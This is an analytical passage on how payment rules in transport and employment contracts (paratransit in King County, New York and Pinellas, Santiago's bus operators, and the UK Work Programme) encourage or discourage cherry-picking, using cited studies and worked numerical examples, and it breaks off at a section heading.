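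Fuller vans mean longer rides, but how much longer is uncertain. Golden and colleagues cite a planning study for Houston which projected that a single call centre, by grouping more trips, would raise trips per hour by 7.1% and lengthen the average ride by 26.9%. A second Houston study, which compared a single centre with four zones whose carriers could cross the boundaries, projected 20% more trips per hour and about half a minute of extra riding time. An agency would have much more reason to worry about crowded schedules if it relied on the first study.

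### An hourly rate in King County

King County paid its contractors $59 for every hour a vehicle was in service, and in 2017 one of its auditors, Larry Brubaker, said that this discouraged efficient trips. South Seattle Emerald's *King County Metro Access Slammed By Audit, Claims of Poor Service* (2017) describes a passenger whose ride from Kenmore to Kirkland went through Ballard and took 61 minutes instead of about 20. According to Mass Transit's *A Service Turnaround*, 73% of trips had one person on board or nobody. The average trip cost $57, compared with a median of $40 among the country's 40 largest paratransit programmes.

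Those figures fit a contractor that stretches its hours, but they don't prove that payment was the cause. The National Academies' survey, published the following year, lists a separate call-centre contractor as handling all bookings, scheduling and dispatch in Seattle. If that was also true in 2017, the firms driving the vans had little say over the route, and the detour through Ballard could have been the result of a badly planned shared ride.

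*Follow-up on Access Paratransit Audit* (Waltmunson, 2018) described a new King County standard under which 97% of each month's trips should take no more than 15 minutes longer than the same journey by bus. It also reported a plan to charge contractors for excessively long rides. Comparing each ride with the bus is better than setting one limit for all trips, because a flat one-hour limit would allow a 55-minute ride to a nearby shop. The King County Auditor's Office's *Follow-up on Paratransit Audit* (2020) reported that a new contract in autumn 2019 tied bonuses and penalties to punctuality and long rides.

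Demand fell from about 80,000 rides a month to fewer than 40,000 in the pandemic, which undermined a before-and-after comparison of the new incentives. The King County Auditor's Office's *Follow-up on Paratransit Audit* (2021) concluded that the incentives' effect was difficult to determine.

### Setting penalties against the payment rule

More than 80% of the agencies in the National Academies' survey tied money to performance. Late trips were the most common trigger, followed by missed trips, complaints, productivity, excessively long rides, time on hold and no-shows. Smaller agencies seem to do this much less. In the wider survey by Golden and colleagues, 8% to 19% of agencies had penalties, depending on the measure of service quality, and 3% to 13% had bonuses.

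A penalty has to exceed what the contractor gains from the behaviour it is meant to deter. Suppose a contractor earns $30 a trip and can fit in one more passenger by making two others late. If the penalty is $10 per late trip, the contractor gains $10, minus a little fuel. If the penalty is $20, it would lose $10, so it doesn't add the passenger.

An on-time average can also hide late service on the hardest trips. In 2013 Washington's transit authority strengthened its penalties for service that fell below 90% on time. If one trip in ten were long and awkward, a contractor could run all of those late and the rest on time, and still reach 90%. Washington also penalized each trip that arrived at least 20 minutes late, down from an earlier limit of 30, which makes this riskier for the contractor.

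When different firms handle scheduling and driving, each will blame the other for a late van, since the driver may have dawdled or the schedule may have been impossible. Washington dealt with this by making its call-centre contractor and its carriers share bonuses and penalties tied to punctuality, according to METRO Magazine's *D.C. Metro shifts paratransit contract model to improve service quality* (2013). Washington also hired another firm to check on them all. Sharing penalties gives both sides a reason to cooperate, although a careful carrier will sometimes be penalised for a bad schedule.

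Some trips are hard to schedule however the operator is paid. Honolulu reimburses its operator's expenses, so the operator gains nothing by favouring short trips. Even so, its booking system marks some requests "no solution found", and staff then look for a cancellation, a taxi or a way to rearrange a run, sometimes until the day of travel. If a long trip is repeatedly left until last, that is a reason to look at the contractor's incentives, but it doesn't prove cherry-picking.

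### Taxis by distance

Taxi firms use their own cars and also carry other customers, so an agency can't buy a block of hours from them. It usually pays by distance, zone or trip. If the distance comes from the driver's own record, the driver can earn more by taking a detour. Agencies in the National Academies' survey often mentioned fraud as a drawback of using taxis, especially with mileage payments.

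The National Academies recommend calculating the distance in advance with the mapping system that the agency's scheduling software uses. Each trip then has a fixed price before the taxi sets off, and the agency can draft the taxi firm's invoice.

A map doesn't show how long a passenger takes to board. The National Academies' *Paratransit Fleet Configurations* (2024) reports that the agency's main taxi contractor in Portland, Oregon, charges the same rate per mile for everybody but a starting fee $15 higher for a wheelchair-accessible taxi. In the three-job example, the extra 20 minutes of boarding added $13.33 to the cost, which a $15 supplement would have covered.

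Paying by the trip works only if the agency knows that the trip happened. New York pays by the hour for its dedicated vans and by the trip, at zone rates, for car services that carry passengers who can walk. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report of the Metropolitan Transportation Authority's Oversight of the Access-A-Ride Program* (2016) criticised managers for relying on contractors' own reports when satellite tracking data were often available. According to METRO Magazine, the authority calculated car-service bills by counting the trips it had assigned, then subtracting cancellations and the occasions when a passenger took a taxi because no car had come. It could therefore still pay for a trip when the car never came.

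The authority was paying for trips assigned rather than trips completed. In 2015 passengers made 4,771 complaints about cars that didn't show up, but the authority made only 586 deductions for replacement taxis. From the difference, the auditors inferred that it may have paid nearly $130,000 for 4,185 trips that never took place. This is a rough estimate, since some complaints may have been mistaken and some passengers never complain.

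### Who sends which trips to taxis

Taxis make sense for long trips that no other passenger can share. A dispatcher can also send a taxi for a late van's next passenger so that the van can catch up. The way the contract pays for vans and taxis determines how far a turn-key contractor's choices depart from the agency's interest.

In an invented example, a van again costs $40 an hour and $0.80 a mile, and two passengers request trips. The first trip is isolated and would occupy a van for an hour and 18 miles, at a cost of $54.40, while a taxi would charge $50. The second is a short trip that would add ten minutes and one mile to a passing van's route, at a cost of $7.47, while a taxi would charge $12. Sending the first passenger by taxi and the second by van costs the least. The example shows what the contractor would gain or lose on each trip under three contracts.

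| Contract | Isolated trip by van | Isolated trip by taxi | Shared trip by van | Shared trip by taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 a trip; contractor pays the taxi | −$24.40 | −$20.00 | $22.53 | $18.00 |
| $52.94 a van hour; contractor pays the taxi | −$1.46 | −$50.00 | $1.36 | −$12.00 |
| $52.94 a van hour; agency pays the taxi, plus a $3 booking fee | −$1.46 | $3.00 | $1.36 | $3.00 |

A contractor paid per trip chooses the cheapest option for both trips, because it keeps whatever it saves. If it is paid by the hour and has to pay taxi fares itself, it keeps everybody on the vans. If the agency pays the taxi fares and adds a fee, the contractor prefers taxis for everybody, and the agency may pay for a taxi and a half-empty van at the same time.

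This may explain why nearly all the agencies in the National Academies' survey whose contractors have taxi subcontractors pay those contractors by the trip. But the per-trip contractor in the table loses at least $20 on the isolated passenger, so it is better off if she stops calling. It also has an incentive to pick the cheapest taxi firm, because it loses no money when a taxi is late unless the agency adds a penalty.

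San Diego's contract resembles the last row. The agency pays its turn-key contractor a monthly fee and a rate per revenue hour for the vans, and reimburses the cost of taxi trips along with a "reservations fee". Taxis carried about 12% of trips in the 2019 financial year. By early 2023, before a strike disrupted the service, taxis and a second outside firm carried 26%. The contract's terms could explain some of that rise, but so could a shortage of drivers. The contract also has bonuses and penalties that may discourage the contractor from handing off trips.

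Before the strike, San Diego's outside firms carried only passengers who could walk, and wheelchair users stayed on the vans. The agency has to be able to show that wheelchair users get equally good service. One item on a compliance checklist in Hernando County's *ADA General Complementary Paratransit Guidelines* is whether every vehicle of a hired taxi or ride-hailing firm is accessible or, if not, whether the agency can document equivalent service.

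An agency can prevent cherry-picking by assigning the trips itself. In one type of New York contract, the MTA, the state authority that runs the city's transit, gives outside carriers a list of trips to make. The carrier can't choose its passengers, though it can still run late or otherwise perform badly.

### Why brokers should not be paid by the trip

A per-trip payment gives a broker a reason to favor cheaper carriers, even though it has no vans of its own to fill and could otherwise choose between carriers impartially. Suppose a broker wins a contract at $30 a trip and hires one carrier at $24 and another at $33. It makes $6 on each trip with the first and loses $3 on each trip with the second. If the cheaper carrier starts missing pick-ups and the broker moves 500 trips a month to the other, the broker's income stays the same and its monthly costs rise by $4,500.

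The bias begins before service starts, when the agency chooses a broker. If it chooses the lowest price per trip, it gets the broker that has arranged to use the cheapest carriers, and that broker may be unable to afford better ones.

Golden and colleagues therefore recommend a *cost-plus* arrangement. The agency agrees an annual budget for the broker's staff and administration, and separately pays the carriers' bills at the rates the broker has negotiated. Moving those 500 trips now costs the agency $4,500 and the broker nothing. The agency, which has to answer to the passengers, then decides whether the better service is worth $4,500.

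They based this advice on ACCESS in Pittsburgh and Outreach in San Jose, which they counted among the most successful brokerages in the country. Because Pittsburgh's broker has no stake in using cheap carriers, it can give some riders a choice of carrier. One of its six zones has two carriers, an unusual arrangement that the National Academies explain as a way to put pressure on poor performers. But most brokers still work for a price per trip.

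Two well-run brokerages are weak evidence for a payment method, since they may have succeeded for other reasons, and San Jose's good reputation didn't last. Golden and colleagues wrote in 2014 that agencies typically audit such brokers' costs. But in 2016 the local transit authority ended its 23-year partnership with Outreach after an audit that METRO Magazine's *Audit leads to Calif. VTA terminating 23-year paratransit partnership* (2016) calls the first ever of the $20 million annual contract. The auditors found that Outreach may have charged up to $7 million a year for services it couldn't document, and they criticised the authority for lax oversight.

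The authority then sued Outreach, alleging that it had billed for rides it never provided, and the FBI searched the broker's offices that November, according to METRO Magazine's *Amid FBI probe, Santa Clara VTA names new paratransit provider* (2016). Neither the lawsuit nor the search proves wrongdoing, but the missing records show why an agency with a cost-plus contract, which pays whatever the carriers charge, has to check what they did. Checks would still have been needed with a per-trip price, as New York's car services show.

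### Separate prices for wheelchair trips

Some agencies keep the per-trip rate but set a different one for wheelchair users. Broward County in Florida pays its carrier a monthly fee plus a rate for each completed trip, with one rate for passengers who can walk and another for those who need an accessible vehicle. The separate rates account for differences in boarding time. The county also supplies the vans and fuel, which removes much of the carrier's extra cost on long trips, but a long trip still takes more of a driver's time than a short one for the same payment.

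Setting the right relative prices doesn't help if all the prices are too low. Across the state in Pinellas County, a local firm, Care Ride, ran the whole service and was paid per trip, with a higher rate for wheelchair users. The National Academies describe the terms as good for the agency and bad for Care Ride, which lost money and went out of business when the contract ended in 2021.

They don't say how much of the loss was due to the pandemic, but a contractor whose income depends on trips can lose much of it when people stay at home. Around Chicago, the bus agency Pace made emergency changes to its contracts in 2020, including standby hours. It then gradually returned to performance-based terms, according to NITA's *ADA Paratransit Triennial Review*.

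Pinellas now pays a national company, Transdev, a monthly fee and an hourly rate to run accessible vans, and the agency's own staff decide which trips go to other companies. Few published figures seem to show how contractors divide easy and hard trips, but the agency's figures for 2022 do. The vans made all 63,886 wheelchair trips. About 80% of the 89,412 other trips went to a taxi company or to UZURV, whose drivers use ordinary cars.

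A trip cost $72.83 on the vans, $21.53 with UZURV and $19.35 by taxi, so the agency fills the two cheaper services first. But the comparison overstates their advantage, because the $72.83 is an average for the whole van fleet, used for wheelchair users and everyone else alike, and the vans carry the passengers who are harder to serve. Taking the easy trips away can also make the remaining van trips more expensive, because the vans have fewer people to group together. The agency's director of mobility services reports that the vans did become less productive, but the National Academies' summary of the case mentions an improvement. New scheduling software also makes the cause of any change hard to isolate.

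The mix of passengers had already become harder to serve. Since 2018 Pinellas has offered disabled riders a cheaper alternative with Uber, Lyft and taxis, and most of those who switched could walk. Wheelchair users now make 42% of paratransit trips there, compared with 20% to 30% in most places. Under a flat rate per trip, this shift would have raised Transdev's average cost per trip but not its fee. The hourly rate lets Transdev carry the remaining passengers without losing money on them.

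## Paying bus operators by passenger, by kilometre or by both

A bus company can favour easy work even though it runs a fixed route and anyone waiting at a stop may board. It has no trip requests to sort through, unlike a paratransit dispatcher, who can put a hospital trip at the end of the queue or hand it to a taxi firm. But a bus driver can race a rival to a crowded stop, or drive past one where a single passenger is waiting. A manager can cancel runs on a quiet route and move the buses to a busy one, or let buses bunch together because spacing them evenly takes effort. The contract determines which of these practices are profitable.

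Under a *gross-cost contract*, the buyer keeps the fares and pays the operator for providing the service, usually by the kilometre or the hour. The operator earns the same whether its buses are full or empty. Under a *net-cost contract*, the operator keeps the fares, and the buyer adds a subsidy if the fares don't cover the cost. The operator has a reason to attract passengers and make sure they pay, but it loses money if a recession or a new metro line draws them away.

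A buyer can also keep the fares and pay the operator a sum per passenger, which needn't equal the fare. Santiago, Chile, combines such a payment with one per kilometre. It has changed the mix several times since 2007, and researchers have studied the results more closely than those in most cities.

### When an extra kilometre is worth running

Navarro (2025), in *On the Right Track?*, a working paper from Cornell University, models how Santiago's operators decide how much service to provide. The transit authority sets the payment per passenger, and operators bid for the payment per kilometre. In simplified form, an extra kilometre is worth running if

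*k* + *p* × *n* + *d* ≥ *c*

Here *k* is the payment per kilometre, *p* the payment per passenger, *n* the number of passengers the extra kilometre adds across all the operator's routes, *d* the fine the operator avoids by running the kilometre, and *c* the cost of running it. The buyer gets the service it contracted for only if this condition holds on every route, including the one where *n* is smallest.

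In an invented example, running a bus costs the operator $1.90 per kilometre. Half the operator's kilometres are on a busy route that attracts two passengers per kilometre, and half are on a quiet route that attracts one passenger every two kilometres. The buyer pays an average of $2 per kilometre under each of four payment rules and imposes no fines.

| Share of pay from passengers | Payment rule | Margin per km, busy route | Margin per km, quiet route |
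|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.60 a passenger | $1.30 | −$1.10 |
| 70% | $1.12 a passenger plus $0.60 a km | $0.94 | −$0.74 |
| 25% | $0.40 a passenger plus $1.50 a km | $0.40 | −$0.20 |
| 0% | $2 a km | $0.10 | $0.10 |

The quiet route loses money once more than about 8% of the pay depends on passenger numbers. The buyer can offset this with a fine for each missed kilometre, which has to exceed $0.74 in the second row but only $0.20 in the third.

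Paying by the passenger can also lead to too few buses on the busy route. Many people who board an extra bus would otherwise have caught the operator's next one, so *n* is smaller than the number who get on. If half of them would have waited, an extra kilometre adds one passenger and brings in $1.60, which is less than it costs, so the operator makes more profit by running fewer, fuller buses.

An operator paid only by the kilometre is willing to serve both routes, but it gains nothing by stopping for passengers, checking their fares or keeping its buses evenly spaced.

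### The war for the fare

Before 2007, most of Santiago's bus drivers depended on passenger fares for their income. In 1979 the government let bus companies choose their own routes, frequencies and fares, and the number of buses and smaller "taxi buses" grew from 4,760 in 1977 to 10,542 in 1989, according to *The Experience of Reforming Bus Concessions in Santiago de Chile* (Hurtubia and Leonhardt, 2021), a history written for the International Transport Forum. Waits became shorter, but congestion, pollution and fares rose, and drivers raced each other along the main avenues. Regulation returned in the 1990s, but the races continued because each bus owner still kept the revenue from their own vehicle. Drivers also discriminated against students, who paid a lower fare.

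Racing is a response to *bunching*. A bus that falls behind schedule finds more people at each stop, which delays it further. The bus behind finds fewer people and catches up, until the two travel as a pair with a long gap behind them. Drivers on a fixed wage lose no pay by staying in the pair, but if they are paid per passenger, the one behind keeps arriving at stops that the bus in front has just emptied, so he has a reason to hang back while a new crowd gathers or to overtake.

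*The War for the Fare* (Johnson, Reiley and Muñoz, 2005) compared bus drivers in Santiago who were paid on commission with drivers at two companies who earned a fixed wage. Most drivers were on commission and received 10% to 20% of each fare, which was then about 50 US cents. They bought information from freelancers known as *sapos* ("frogs"), who stood at bus stops, wrote down when each bus passed, and told the next driver how far ahead his rival was. In a survey, 63% of the drivers on commission said they always tried to pass the bus in front when the two were travelling together.

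The researchers recorded when buses arrived at points along 32 routes, mostly through observers at the roadside, with some satellite tracking data and some of the sapos' own notes. They didn't time passengers. They calculated waits from the spacing of the buses, using a standard formula for passengers who turn up at random:

average wait = (1 + CV²) ÷ (2 × buses per hour)

The *coefficient of variation* (CV) is the standard deviation of the intervals between buses divided by their average. With six buses an hour, passengers wait an average of 5 minutes if the buses are evenly spaced, 6.25 minutes if the CV is 0.5, and 10 minutes if it is 1.

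Buses kept more even intervals when their drivers were on commission. In the published version of their paper, Johnson, Reiley and Muñoz (2015) estimate that passengers waited 13% less as a result than with fixed-wage drivers. In the 2005 version, they estimated that passengers on fixed-wage routes waited roughly 10% longer.

The commission drivers also had 67% more accidents per kilometre. In police data for about six months of 2004, their buses caused 5.02 accidents per million kilometres, compared with 2.88 for the fixed-wage buses. The fixed-wage rate is based on only 39 accidents. Chance could easily have made that count anywhere from about 28 to 53, but even 53 would give a rate of 3.9, well below the commission drivers' rate.

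Differences between the routes are a more serious concern. *How do driver compensation schemes affect bus system performance?*, an earlier United Nations paper on the same comparison, reports that the two fixed-wage companies had recently won concessions for routes that fed metro stations. The researchers measured waiting times on similar routes, but the accident rates cover the buses of each type across the city. A bus on a crowded central avenue probably has more accidents than a feeder bus, however its driver is paid. The fixed-wage companies may also have hired calmer drivers or attracted them by offering a wage.

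If the whole difference in accidents was due to pay, the commission system caused about 1,650 extra accidents a year over the 774 million kilometres its buses drove. In return, a passenger who would otherwise have waited eight minutes waited about seven. Few public authorities would openly accept that trade.

No owner could easily have ended drivers' competition for passengers alone. Santiago had about 8,000 buses and as many as 3,000 owners, who shared depots and inspectors but not revenue. Johnson and colleagues point out that if one owner had switched to a fixed wage, drivers on commission would have taken that bus's passengers. The city therefore had to change the pay of everyone on a route at once.

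### Fixed revenue and the indices that followed

It did so overnight in February 2007, with a new system called Transantiago. Large companies replaced the small owners, passengers paid by smart card, and the races stopped. But the technology for dividing revenue between the companies wasn't ready, so the authorities agreed to pay each operator a fixed amount until May, regardless of how many passengers it carried or buses it ran.

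Operators saved money on every bus they left in the depot, so they had little reason to send out the promised number. Waits and journey times rose sharply, and crowds built up at the stops. The payment rule was only one cause. Planners had cut the fleet to about 4,500 buses in the tender, after a more realistic scenario had called for nearly 6,700, and the new network forced many people to change buses. Hurtubia and Leonhardt call the result one of Chile's biggest public policy failures.

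The operators' original contracts in Santiago guaranteed them 90% of the revenue they would have received at the expected level of demand. An operator that lost half its passengers would have lost only a tenth of its income. The contracts allowed for fines, and in principle for termination, but the city couldn't do without companies that ran up to a thousand buses each. *Power of Incentive Schemes, Provision of Quality and Monitoring* (Batarce and Galilea, 2013), a study of Santiago, describes the general danger of fixed-price contracts. An operator that keeps whatever it saves has a strong incentive to be efficient, but it can also save by giving passengers a worse service.

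The authorities responded with a series of indices, each of which closed a gap left by the one before.

The first index compared the seats an operator had on the road every half hour with the number in its operating plan, and multiplied its revenue by the result. An operator that provided 85% of the planned seats received 85% of the money. The average rose from 0.85 in September 2007 to 0.99 in March 2011. However, the index added up seats across the whole company, so an operator could put extra buses on a busy service, neglect a quiet one, and still reach its total. The equal-return condition predicts this, because a seat counted the same on either service but was probably worth more to the company on one of them.

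The authorities then calculated the index separately for each service and direction and included the kilometres travelled. They also added a frequency index, the share of scheduled trips that ran. In the morning peak, it rose from 0.75 in August 2008 to 0.95 in June 2011. A company can run every trip and still send its buses out in groups, so the authorities also used a regularity index, based on the coefficient of variation. It rose less, and less steadily, from 0.74 to 0.83 over the same period.

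By mid-2011, some drivers were skipping stops to meet these targets. Operators also showed little concern about passengers who didn't pay. Every index measured buses, and only 20% to 30% of an operator's revenue depended on passengers, so a company could do better if its bus skipped a crowded stop and stayed on schedule than if it stopped and ran late.

### The switch to paying for passengers

In 2012 the government renegotiated the contracts so that about 70% of operators' income depended on passengers carried and 30% on kilometres run. It intended the kilometre payment to cover the marginal cost of running a bus, so that operators would keep serving quiet routes, known in Santiago as "social services".

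In the example above, the $0.60 a kilometre paid with a 70% passenger share might cover fuel, but not the driver's wages or the bus. That may be enough to keep tonight's last trip on a quiet route running, but not to make the route worth staffing in the long run.

Batarce and Ávila (2020) found in *Misguided quality incentives* that after the 2012 renegotiation, operators kept slightly closer to their required frequencies, but their buses ran less regularly. A second renegotiation in 2013 led to lower fines, no change in how well operators met their frequency targets, and a further fall in regularity.

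They also modelled an operator under a contract like Santiago's to find when it would provide all its contracted kilometres, and derived a formula for setting the payments per kilometre and per passenger to achieve this. When they tested the model's results against data, they concluded that Santiago's payments did not give operators enough reason to comply. In their analysis, as in the simpler condition above, the right level of each payment depends on the other. A buyer that cuts the payment per kilometre has to replace the lost incentive with a higher payment per passenger or larger fines, and on a route with few passengers only the fines will have much effect.

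Regularity dropped, even though drivers before 2007 had spaced their buses better when they were paid per passenger. In 2012, however, the money went to the companies, while the drivers still received fixed pay. A driver who hung back to even out the gaps, or waited for someone running to the stop, earned nothing extra. The companies could have passed the incentive on, but would have had to design a bonus, negotiate it with their drivers and accept the risks. The renegotiation also reduced the number of operators, lengthened some routes and introduced several new quality indices, so the change in payment may not explain everything that happened.

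Chaparro, Galilea and colleagues (2020, *Application of an incentive for bus drivers to achieve an improvement*) tested what would happen if the incentive did reach the drivers. In a field experiment with one Transantiago operator, they offered some drivers money for carrying more passengers and compared the change in those drivers' results with that of other drivers. On long routes, drivers with the bonus carried 9% more passengers. There was also some evidence that they drove 3% more slowly, which would add almost two minutes to an hour's ride.

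The researchers had looked at speed to see whether drivers rewarded for one task would neglect another. Drivers slowed down, although Santiago's history might suggest that they would speed up. The bonus came on top of a secure wage and applied inside a single company, whereas drivers in the old system depended on fares and competed with other owners' buses. Drivers can pick up a few more passengers by stopping at every stop and waiting for latecomers, but they have more reason to race when their whole income is at stake.

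An experiment with one operator can't show what a permanent, citywide bonus would do. Some of the extra passengers might otherwise have caught the next bus, in which case the bonus rewarded the driver without benefiting the city. Still, the 9% increase suggests that drivers on fixed pay had been leaving a fair number of people behind.

By 2017 the government wanted to reverse the ratio, with 75% of pay from kilometres and 25% from passengers. The 2012 formula hadn't solved fare evasion, and it had made operators resist any route change that might reduce their passenger numbers. Officials considered dropping the passenger payment, but kept it so that operators would still have a reason to make people pay. They planned to add up to 10% to the revenue of operators that exceeded a regularity threshold, and to deduct up to 7.5% from those that repeatedly missed their targets. They also proposed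 abolishing the frequency index because they suspected that companies would run pointless trips to satisfy it.

The next government cancelled the tender in 2018, partly on legal grounds and partly because it believed the 75% share would encourage operators to run empty buses. In the example, each empty kilometre would bring in $1.50 and cost $1.90, so an operator would gain from it only if the bus and driver would otherwise be idle, as they might well be at midday, or if the kilometre avoided a fine. The authority can prevent this by paying only for timetabled kilometres, which it needs to do anyway to control its budget.

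### Why operators met one target and missed the other

Frequency and regularity both shorten waits. In Navarro's example, four buses serve a route between seven and eight in the morning. Passengers wait an average of 7.5 minutes if the buses are evenly spaced and 10.4 minutes if they leave at the uneven times he gives.

Satellite data from late 2022 show that Santiago's operators ran almost exactly as many buses as their contracts required but spaced them less evenly than planned. They could be fined for running too few buses or for spacing them unevenly. Navarro infers that the fines for uneven spacing were smaller than the cost of spacing buses as planned.

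He estimates that cost with a model of how operators choose their service. A 10% increase in frequency raises an operator's costs by about 6.4%, while a 10% improvement in regularity, meaning a 10% lower coefficient of variation, raises them by about 11.4%. Extra buses need drivers, but some of the existing supervisors and office staff can handle a larger operation. Keeping buses evenly spaced requires dispatchers to watch the whole route and hold back buses that catch up with the one ahead.

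Adding a bus and spacing buses more evenly may both attract passengers and avoid fines, but only the added bus earns more kilometre payment, because better spacing doesn't change the distance travelled. Regularity therefore earns the operator less than frequency and costs more to provide. A buyer that sets equal fines for a 10% shortfall in each should expect the operator to deliver the frequency but not the regularity.

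Navarro estimated the costs by working out what costs would make the operators' choices profitable, not from the operators' accounts. A target they often missed will therefore tend to look expensive, so the estimates are not independent proof of this explanation. His cost formula is also built up from labour, with no separate terms for fuel or for buying buses, both of which matter more for frequency than for spacing.

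A reform at the end of 2022 provided a better test. As contracts for more than 40% of routes expired, the authority began to check frequency and regularity on those routes in uniform 30-minute windows instead of periods of two to three hours. An operator that has to send out 15 buses in three hours can reach the right total by sending five in the first two hours and ten in the last. With half-hour windows, it has to send two or three in each.

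Navarro compared these routes, before and after the reform, with those of the one operator whose contract didn't change. The two groups had followed similar trends before the reform. On the reformed routes, the coefficient of variation fell by about 16%. Frequency rose by less than 3%, which could have been due to chance, as one would expect if operators were already meeting the frequency target. Ridership rose by about 11%.

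The improvement in regularity appears in every version of his analysis, although its size varies. The ridership result is less certain, because it is statistically significant at the 5% level only in the version that also adjusts for differences between operators. There were only about half a dozen operators, and all the comparison routes belonged to one of them, so anything unusual at that company would distort the results.

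An 11% increase in ridership is also large for such a small improvement in service. Waits fell by about 8%, which is less than half a minute if the average wait was a little over five minutes, as in Navarro's model of the morning peak. He measured ridership by counting smart-card taps, so a new operator that persuaded more people to pay would seem to have attracted more passengers.

At the same time, the authority divided the routes into smaller packages, and some operators lost most of their routes to others. The figures therefore reflect the combined effect of the reforms, although the regrouping may have made buses less regular. Using data from before the reform, Navarro finds that where fewer companies shared the services between two places, buses were somewhat less frequent but more evenly spaced. A 10% increase in a standard index of market concentration went with 1.6% lower frequency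 and a 2.4% lower coefficient of variation in the intervals between buses. A single company can coordinate all its departures on a street, while rivals have no reason to coordinate with each other. If smaller packages made even spacing harder, the effect of the stricter checks may have been larger than 16%.

The fines for long waits are still too small, according to Navarro's simulations. With service targets set at the level best for the city as a whole, the fine that produces the greatest total benefit is $85 for each minute by which waits exceed the target, and the gain is about $0.1 million per morning peak. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions about costs, passengers and traffic. The more useful lesson for other buyers is that Santiago got more regular buses by checking more often, without first finding the perfect balance between paying by kilometre and paying by passenger.

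### How much pay, and how much freedom

Skåne, a region in southern Sweden, added per-passenger payments to gross-cost contracts, but there is no proof that ridership rose as a result. The payments may still have had some effect, since ridership varies for many reasons and a small gain is hard to detect. However, if the buyer decides the routes, timetable and fares, the operator can attract passengers only by running on time, keeping its buses clean and employing helpful drivers.

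Each of those costs money. Suppose an operator could gain 100,000 passengers a year by spending $50,000 on training and cleaning. At $0.30 a passenger it would earn only $30,000, so it wouldn't spend the money. At $0.60 it would make a profit of $10,000. The $0.30 payment wouldn't change the operator's behaviour, but the buyer would still owe it for every passenger who came because of a new housing estate or a rise in petrol prices.

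The simulation study *How do different payment schemes to operators affect public transport concessions?* finds that paying per passenger encourages the operator to carry more people only until the payment reaches a certain value. Raising it further doesn't change the service, and if the operator has already done everything it can to attract passengers, the increase only makes the contract more expensive. Payments for frequency strongly influence the operator's decisions, and the regulator can use them to steer the service towards what is best for society.

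The share of pay that comes from passengers therefore doesn't reliably show how strong the incentive is. Santiago's operators got 70% of their pay from passengers, but the state still controlled the network, and the drivers, who decided whether to stop, didn't receive the money. In the field experiment, a bonus paid directly to drivers worked because they controlled stopping and waiting.

London began with gross-cost contracts, moved to net-cost ones in the 1990s, and later returned to gross-cost contracts with bonuses and deductions for reliability, known as quality incentive contracts. Because the transport authority plans the routes and sets the fares, an operator has limited influence over how many people travel. It has much more control over whether its buses run as promised, so a reliability payment rewards the operator for its own work and leaves most of the risk from fares and the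 economy with the authority.

A buyer that wants operators to respond to demand has to give them some freedom, for instance to retime buses or propose new routes. But when Santiago's operators had complete freedom in the 1980s, they crowded onto the avenues with the most passengers. An operator with freedom and a passenger payment will serve quiet districts only if the kilometre payment makes that worthwhile or a binding minimum timetable requires it.

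Gómez-Lobo and Briones, who reviewed bus contracts in several Latin American cities, favour making operators bear some of the risk of low ridership, along with payments linked to how they run the service. They argue that fines alone can't guarantee good service, especially where the authority lacks experienced staff and its procedures are slow. To fine an operator for a skipped stop, an inspector has to notice it, record it and defend the fine if the operator appeals. An operator paid by passenger loses money as soon as the bus drives past people waiting, though the driver loses nothing without a share in the payment. Fines also depend on the authority's equipment. For its early service indices, Santiago's authority hired people to stand at depots and stops and count buses until the buses had working satellite tracking.

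## Paying by results in employment and rehabilitation contracts

An unemployed person may find a job without a contractor's help, whereas a bus kilometre exists only because the operator ran it. A buyer who pays for each client in work will therefore pay for some jobs that clients would have found anyway, a cost known as *deadweight*.

Governments call this kind of contract *payment by results*. In employment services, the result is usually that a client starts a job or keeps one for three or six months. Many contracts add a fee for each client who joins.

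### Jobs found and jobs caused

In an invented example, a contractor earns £4,000 for each client who finds a job and keeps it for six months. It has 100 clients who are close to finding work and 100 who are a long way from it.

| | Easier clients | Harder clients |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs without help | 60 | 5 |
| Jobs with help | 65 | 25 |
| Cost of helping all 100 | £40,000 | £120,000 |
| Extra payments from helping them | £20,000 | £80,000 |

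The contractor makes the most money if it helps no one, collecting £240,000 for the easier clients and £20,000 for the harder ones, all for jobs they would have found anyway. Ranking contractors by job rate would also mislead the buyer, because a contractor that took only easier clients and gave them no help would score 60%, while one that took only harder clients and helped them all would score 25%.

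A contractor wants clients who are likely to find a job anyway, but which clients it helps depends on how much the help improves their chances, and at what cost. It can seldom observe that improvement, so it may instead judge by a client's overall prospects, using what it can see, such as good health and recent experience. In the example that would be a mistake, because an extra job costs £8,000 among the easier clients and £6,000 among the harder ones.

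If the buyer raises the payment to £7,000, the contractor gains by helping the harder clients. But the buyer also pays the higher price for the 60 easier clients who find work by themselves. The buyer now pays £595,000 for 85 jobs. The contractor caused 20 of them, so each additional job costs the buyer almost £30,000.

Buyers can reduce deadweight, or payment for jobs people would have found anyway, by waiting before they refer anyone. The Public Accounts Committee's *Work programme*, a British parliamentary report from 2014, gives an official estimate that about 90% of people claiming benefits find a job within a year. A buyer that waits a year therefore refers only the rest, though some of them would also eventually find work without help.

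A buyer can also estimate how many clients would find work without help and pay only for jobs above that number. If the estimate is 15 in 100 and a recession cuts the true figure to 10, a contractor that adds five jobs earns nothing. If a boom raises the true figure to 20, a contractor that does nothing collects five payments.

### The Work Programme's nine prices

The Work Programme, which ran in Great Britain from 2011 to 2017, tied an unusually large share of contractors' income to results. The Department for Work and Pensions divided the country into 18 areas and randomly assigned the clients in each area to one of two or three main contractors. Most people joined after nine to twelve months with the public job centres. The department left contractors largely free to decide how to help clients.

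A contractor received a small fee when a client joined, until the ministry abolished that fee in April 2014. It received a larger payment once the client had worked for three or six months, and further payments every four weeks if the client stayed in work. Rees, Whitworth and Carter calculate in *Support for all in the UK Work Programme* (2013) that about 10% of the potential income came from joining fees, 25% from getting clients into work and 65% from keeping them there. The split in the previous programme was roughly 40%, 30% and 30%.

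The ministry sorted clients into nine payment groups with different prices to discourage contractors from creaming and parking. The most a contractor could earn for a client ranged from £3,810 for a young person on Jobseeker's Allowance to £13,720 for someone who had recently moved from the old incapacity benefit to its replacement. The ministry expected higher prices to make harder clients worth the extra effort, and so narrow the gap between their chances of finding work and those of other clients.

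A client's group depended mainly on the benefit they claimed. Chris Grayling, the employment minister, defended this as simple to administer and hard to dispute. He accepted that clients within each group would vary but thought a broad average would do.

Contractors also had to promise a minimum level of service. *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes* (Carter and Whitworth, 2015) reports that many of these promises were too vague to enforce and that clients often didn't know about them, so preventing cherry-picking depended mostly on the nine prices.

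### Two clients at one price

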